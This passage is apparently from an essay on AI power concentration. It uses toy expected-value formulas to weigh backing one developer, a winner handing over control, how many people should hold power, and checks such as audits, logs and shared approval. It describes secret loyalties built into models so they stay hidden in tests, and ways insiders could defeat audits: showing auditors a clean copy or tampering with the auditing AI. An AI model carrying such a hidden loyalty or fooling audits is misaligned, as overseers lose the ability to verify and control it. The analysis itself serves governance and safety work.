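Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 1 and *P* is 0.4. If the other winners would create a poor future worth 0.1, the intended actor needs more than a 33% chance of being the winner. If they would create a future worse than extinction, worth −0.5, the intended actor needs more than a 60% chance.

These thresholds are high in a crowded field. Each of ten evenly matched contenders has a 10% chance of winning. To reach 33%, the intended actor would have to be 4.5 times as likely to win as each of its rivals, and to reach 60%, 13.5 times as likely. These figures leave out any advantage from ruthlessness. If two of the nine rivals are ruthless and hold three lottery tickets each, as in the earlier example, while the other seven hold one each, the intended actor needs 6.5 tickets to reach 33% and 19.5 to reach 60%. But in a field of three equals, each already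 has a 33% chance, so a small advantage would be enough to pass the lower threshold.

Selection for ruthlessness hurts the backer by lowering both *q* and *B*. Evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests both effects are small, but they could be very different in a struggle without rules.

Someone as pessimistic as MacAskill about the future might choose a much lower *P*. If *P* is 0.08, within the 5–10% range he gave for the future as a whole, and *B* is 0.01, the threshold falls to about 7%, assuming the intended actor would achieve everything of value. If that actor would probably miss a narrow target too, so that *G* is only 0.2, the threshold rises to 37%. Backers who are pessimistic about shared power therefore need a reason to think their own group would avoid the mistakes they expect from everyone else. If Herd is right to be optimistic about secure rulers, and *B* is higher than *P*,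 concentration is better whoever wins.

### If someone will win anyway

The best reply to the objection starts from the fact that no donor or employee gets to choose between concentrated and shared power. If some contender will gain concentrated control whatever a backer does, the backer can affect only which contender it is. Refusing to help a decent group would then only improve its rivals' chances.

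In practice, support probably affects both who would win and how likely anyone is to win. Suppose that backing moves a probability *b* from worse winners to the intended actor, and a probability *a* from shared power to concentrated control. The value of the future changes by

*b*(*G* − *B*) + *a*(*qG* + (1 − *q*)*B* − *P*).

The first term is the gain from a better winner. The second is the loss from making concentration more likely, if concentration is worth less on average than shared power. With the first set of values and *q* at 0.2, concentration is worth 0.28. If support makes it 10 percentage points more likely, the loss is 0.012. Shifting 5 percentage points of probability from worse winners to the intended actor gains 0.045, for a net effect of +0.033. Shifting only 1 point gains 0.009, for a net effect of −0.003.

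Rearranging the formula shows that backing helps if *b* is greater than *a* times the difference between the earlier threshold and *q*. Here the difference is 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13, so *b* must be more than 13% of *a*. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping *a* at 10 points and *q* at 20%.

| Assumption changed | Threshold for *q* | *b* needed for support to help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1.3 points |
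| Other winners are terrible (*B* = −0.5) | 60% | 4.0 points |
| Competing spoils the intended actor (*G* = 0.6) | 60% | 4.0 points |
| Shared power works well (*P* = 0.6) | 56% | 3.6 points |
| Shared power works badly (*P* = 0.2) | 11% | None |

If supporting one side makes concentration more likely, it also gives a terrible rival more chances to win. This weakens the common argument that a terrible rival is a reason to make sure the right side wins. When *B* is −0.5, moving 5 points to the intended actor is still worthwhile, but the total gain falls from 0.033 to 0.015.

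The objection therefore defeats only part of the case for backing one group. A group's good values are not enough to justify bringing about concentrated control that would otherwise be unlikely, but they can justify helping the group against worse contenders if the help does little to make concentration more likely.

Nobody can measure *a* or *b*, and every contender's supporters can say that someone will win anyway. Suppose three groups each have supporters who think theirs is the intended actor. Each set of supporters makes concentration 10 points more likely and moves 5 points to its own group from the other two. The transfers cancel out, but the increases in concentration add up to 30 points. By each group's own estimate, the future is worse by 0.036.

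The benefit of backing a group also depends on which rival's chances fall. Shifting one percentage point of the chance of winning to a group worth 1 gains 0.015 if it comes from a rival worth −0.5, but only 0.001 if it comes from a rival worth 0.9. Support for one safety-minded company may mostly reduce another's chances, since they compete for many of the same researchers and customers.

### The case for staying at the frontier

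Anthropic defends its existence with a version of this reply. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic tries to give its AI, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In terms of the formula, Anthropic is betting that *a* is close to zero and *b* is not. The company used similar reasoning when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on an essay by Amodei, relays the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing.

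In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives another argument, which doesn't require Anthropic to win. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because they attract staff and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

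If he is right, a careful developer can raise *B* and *P* as well as its own chance of winning. Suppose there is a 50% chance of concentrated control, and someone other than the intended actor would win in four-fifths of those cases. Raising *B* from 0.1 to 0.15 would then add 0.02 to the value of the future, as much as moving about 2 percentage points of probability from worse winners to the intended actor.

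Amodei acknowledges that this strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A higher *b* may therefore come with a higher *a*. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his examples include holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away companies controlled from China. These decisions count in Anthropic's favour, but, as with OpenAI's cancelled launch, a company can still use a model internally while it delays release.

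In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. But Karpf also reports that the heads of two rival developers, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal.

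Mowshowitz writes that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Under the formula, backing such a company can lower the value of the future. Suppose *G* is 0.3, which is better than the 0.1 expected from other winners but worse than the 0.4 expected from shared power. Support that makes concentration 10 points more likely and moves 5 points to the better company now lowers the value of the future by 0.016.

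Anthropic does not ask for concentrated control. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. They also tell Claude to treat being persuaded that helping one entity gain outsized power would be beneficial as a strong sign of manipulation. Still, a developer that stays at the frontier to influence others could end up with a decisive advantage without seeking one.

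### Winning control and then giving it up

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) argues that a small group may have to take drastic action to stop AI from destroying humanity, but should not decide what happens afterwards. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but doesn't expect one. He thinks that once the danger has passed, the group should hand the future to a process that leaves room for moral progress. It would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place for ever, and he thinks the same would be true of any modern society.

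This plan depends on the winner giving up control once the danger has passed. Suppose shared power would then be worth 0.8, and a winner who kept control would produce a future worth 0.1. The plan beats shared power today, which is worth 0.4, only if the chance of a handover is above 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). This chance has to be an average over everyone who might win.

Soares thinks the chance is better than cynics expect. Making a powerful AI safe enough to end the danger would take unusual competence and good sense, and he expects people with those qualities to be more willing to give up control. He adds that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future. If he is right, winning would select for good values, and premise 3 would be false.

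His argument is most convincing if making AI safe is very hard and whoever solves the problem keeps control of the result. A thief or a government could take over a safe AI without the wisdom needed to build it. The researchers he has in mind may not run the companies that employ them. If making AI safe is fairly easy, many less thoughtful contenders could manage it.

Even a sincere winner would have to choose the process that takes over. One commenter on the essay objected that no neutral procedure exists, because people's values could develop in many directions and whoever picks the method influences the result. Another replied that humans agree more than this suggests, and that in a universe with abundant resources, people who disagree could live in different ways. The winner would still have a lot of influence over what came next, though the objection doesn't show that every handover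 would be equally bad.

In arguing for emergency action, Soares is not endorsing the company currently in front. He signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories reject what they call Anthropic's reckless attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good".

### The One Ring

In *The Lord of the Rings*, wise and powerful characters refuse to take the One Ring because they fear what its power would do to them. A project with a decisive advantage might deter the same kind of people. If so, some of the best possible winners would never enter the race.

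The comparison also casts doubt on *G*, because a group that no longer needed anyone else would lose one of its reasons to behave well. Such a group would also attract power-seekers who wanted to take it over.

Gaining that much power over people without their consent may also wrong them, even if the winner treats them well, just as slavery wrongs a slave whose master is kind. Subtracting 0.1 from both *G* and *B* to represent this wrong raises the first threshold from 33% to 44%. Someone who thinks that nobody may take such power, whatever the benefits, would reject the calculation altogether.

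These considerations don't rule out every centralised project, since one could still be the least bad option. Two or three projects could check one another, though they might also collude. A large international coalition would be easier to justify if citizens had approved it and could oversee it, but there may not be time for that if AI advances very quickly.

### How many people should hold power

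Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that about ten thousand to a million people should share power if the aim is to achieve nearly the best possible future. This assumes that they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do.

The simplest model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use the distant universe to create as much flourishing as possible. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. Nearly everyone else is an "easygoer", who cares mostly about what happens closer to home. After an auction of the universe's resources, the bodhisattvas and rivals divide its distant regions between them, and the value of the future equals the bodhisattvas' share.

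Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A ruling group of ten random people would achieve only 0.1% of the possible value on average, because it would almost certainly contain no bodhisattva. A thousand people would achieve about 9%, ten thousand about 43%, and a hundred thousand about 50%. Adding more people would hardly help, because the group would already contain about as many rivals as bodhisattvas.

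Someone who backs one group in effect claims to be able to recognise a bodhisattva. Suppose a backer's judgement is right 99% of the time about both bodhisattvas and everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, someone the backer identifies as one has only about a 1% chance of being one. The backer needs either much better evidence or a reason to think that bodhisattvas are more common. Forethought's rough range is from one person in four to one in a million. If one in four is right, someone the backer identifies as a bodhisattva has a 97% chance of being one.

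Larger groups have other advantages. If everyone values a shared good a thousandth as much as their own favourite project, funding it only makes sense when at least a thousand people pool their resources. Ten to a hundred powerholders might also be enough for each to have equals who are willing to disagree. But every extra person adds a small chance of including a "destroyer" who can ruin everything alone. When Forethought adds destroyers to the bodhisattva model, the best number of powerholders is about ten thousand.

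These numbers depend on guesses about how common each kind of person is. The models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and any tendency of contests to select bad winners. Forethought expects both to favour sharing power more widely. Employees of one company may also be much more alike than random people, so a company with ten thousand employees might offer much less moral diversity than its size suggests. Forethought concludes that preventing small groups from seizing power matters more than preventing milder forms of concentration, such as rising inequality of wealth.

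### Can rules change who wins?

The calculations so far assume that the rules of the contest are fixed, but companies and governments could change them. Some changes would make ruthlessness less useful, and others would stop a winner from gaining unchecked control, though a ruthless contender will look for ways around all of them.

Mergers and lower enmity both make the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Merging five teams into three cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 33% when the teams are complete enemies, µ is 2 and nobody's capability is known. Rivals could lower enmity by promising each other a share of the benefits. Losing would then be less bad, so contenders would have less reason to cut corners on safety, which weakens premise 2. But a ruthless contender could break its promise after winning, when nobody could enforce it. It could also join a merger and take control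 from inside, as Apex AI does in the scenario from 80,000 Hours. Mergers may also make concentrated control more likely.

Limits on the speed of AI progress could keep a small lead from becoming decisive. This weakens premise 1, the claim that control goes to whoever wins the contest, because a winner would still face strong rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that companies in democracies agree on such limits, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He wants democratic governments to then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

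A developer could accept the limits in public and keep racing in secret. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down while its rivals don't can have almost no chance of winning, so an agreement that nobody checks could help whoever breaks it win. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary, so a company could sign it for the publicity and then ignore it.

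Limiting exclusive access would stop a few insiders from keeping the strongest AI to themselves. This weakens premise 2 by making secrecy less useful. In its safety policy, Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers restrict and monitor what everyone, including the chief executive, can do with it. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

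An insider could get around these limits by claiming an emergency, using an undeclared model, or gaining control of the logs. Sharing information more widely inside the company would make this harder, but it conflicts with security. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see its full risk reports. At least 200 employees must still see them, while the rest get versions with a few passages removed.

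Audits could make secret loyalties a less reliable route to power, which also weakens premise 2. Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Examining the training matters because someone who gives a model a secret loyalty may design it to stay hidden in tests. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

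If each of five independent audits had a 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty, at least one would find it 83% of the time. But an insider could give every auditor the same clean copy of the model and deploy a different one, so that all five audits would miss the loyalty. The insider could also add the loyalty after the last audit, or tamper with the AI that the auditors use. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined, and check it again after every update.

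The results also need consequences that don't give the company a reason to hide problems. GovAI reports that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An independent auditor should have less to lose from reporting problems, unless its income depends on the company.

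Training AI systems to refuse to help with coups could be another check. People seizing power have historically needed many helpers, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that can refuse. But their constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has specialised models that don't fully fit it. Someone who controls training could also make a version that obeys.

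Screening leaders for dark traits would weaken premise 3 by keeping some of the worst people out of the contest. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 candidates have dangerous traits, and that a test catches 14 of them but wrongly rejects 98 of the others. The share of dangerous people among the remaining candidates falls from 2% to 0.7%. If the dangerous candidates are good at lying and the test catches only four of them, the share falls only to 1.8%. Confidential interviews with former colleagues would be harder to manipulate than a questionnaire. But a founder who controls the board could refuse to be screened, and a head of state could punish whoever proposed it.

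Shared control is the most direct challenge to premise 1, because winning the contest would no longer put one person or small group in charge. Suppose using the most powerful AI for certain purposes requires approval from three of five independent bodies, each with a 10% chance of being willing to abuse it. The chance that at least three are willing is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single body. Requiring all five to approve would make abuse even less likely, but any one of them could then block an urgent and necessary decision.

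These figures assume that the five bodies decide independently. A ruthless contender would try to fill several of them with allies or supply the AI advisers they all use. A 5% chance that one contender could steer all five in this way would raise the chance of abuse from 0.9% to about 5.8%. The bodies would therefore need separate appointments, staff and AI advisers before the most capable AI existed, while each still had enough power to insist on them.
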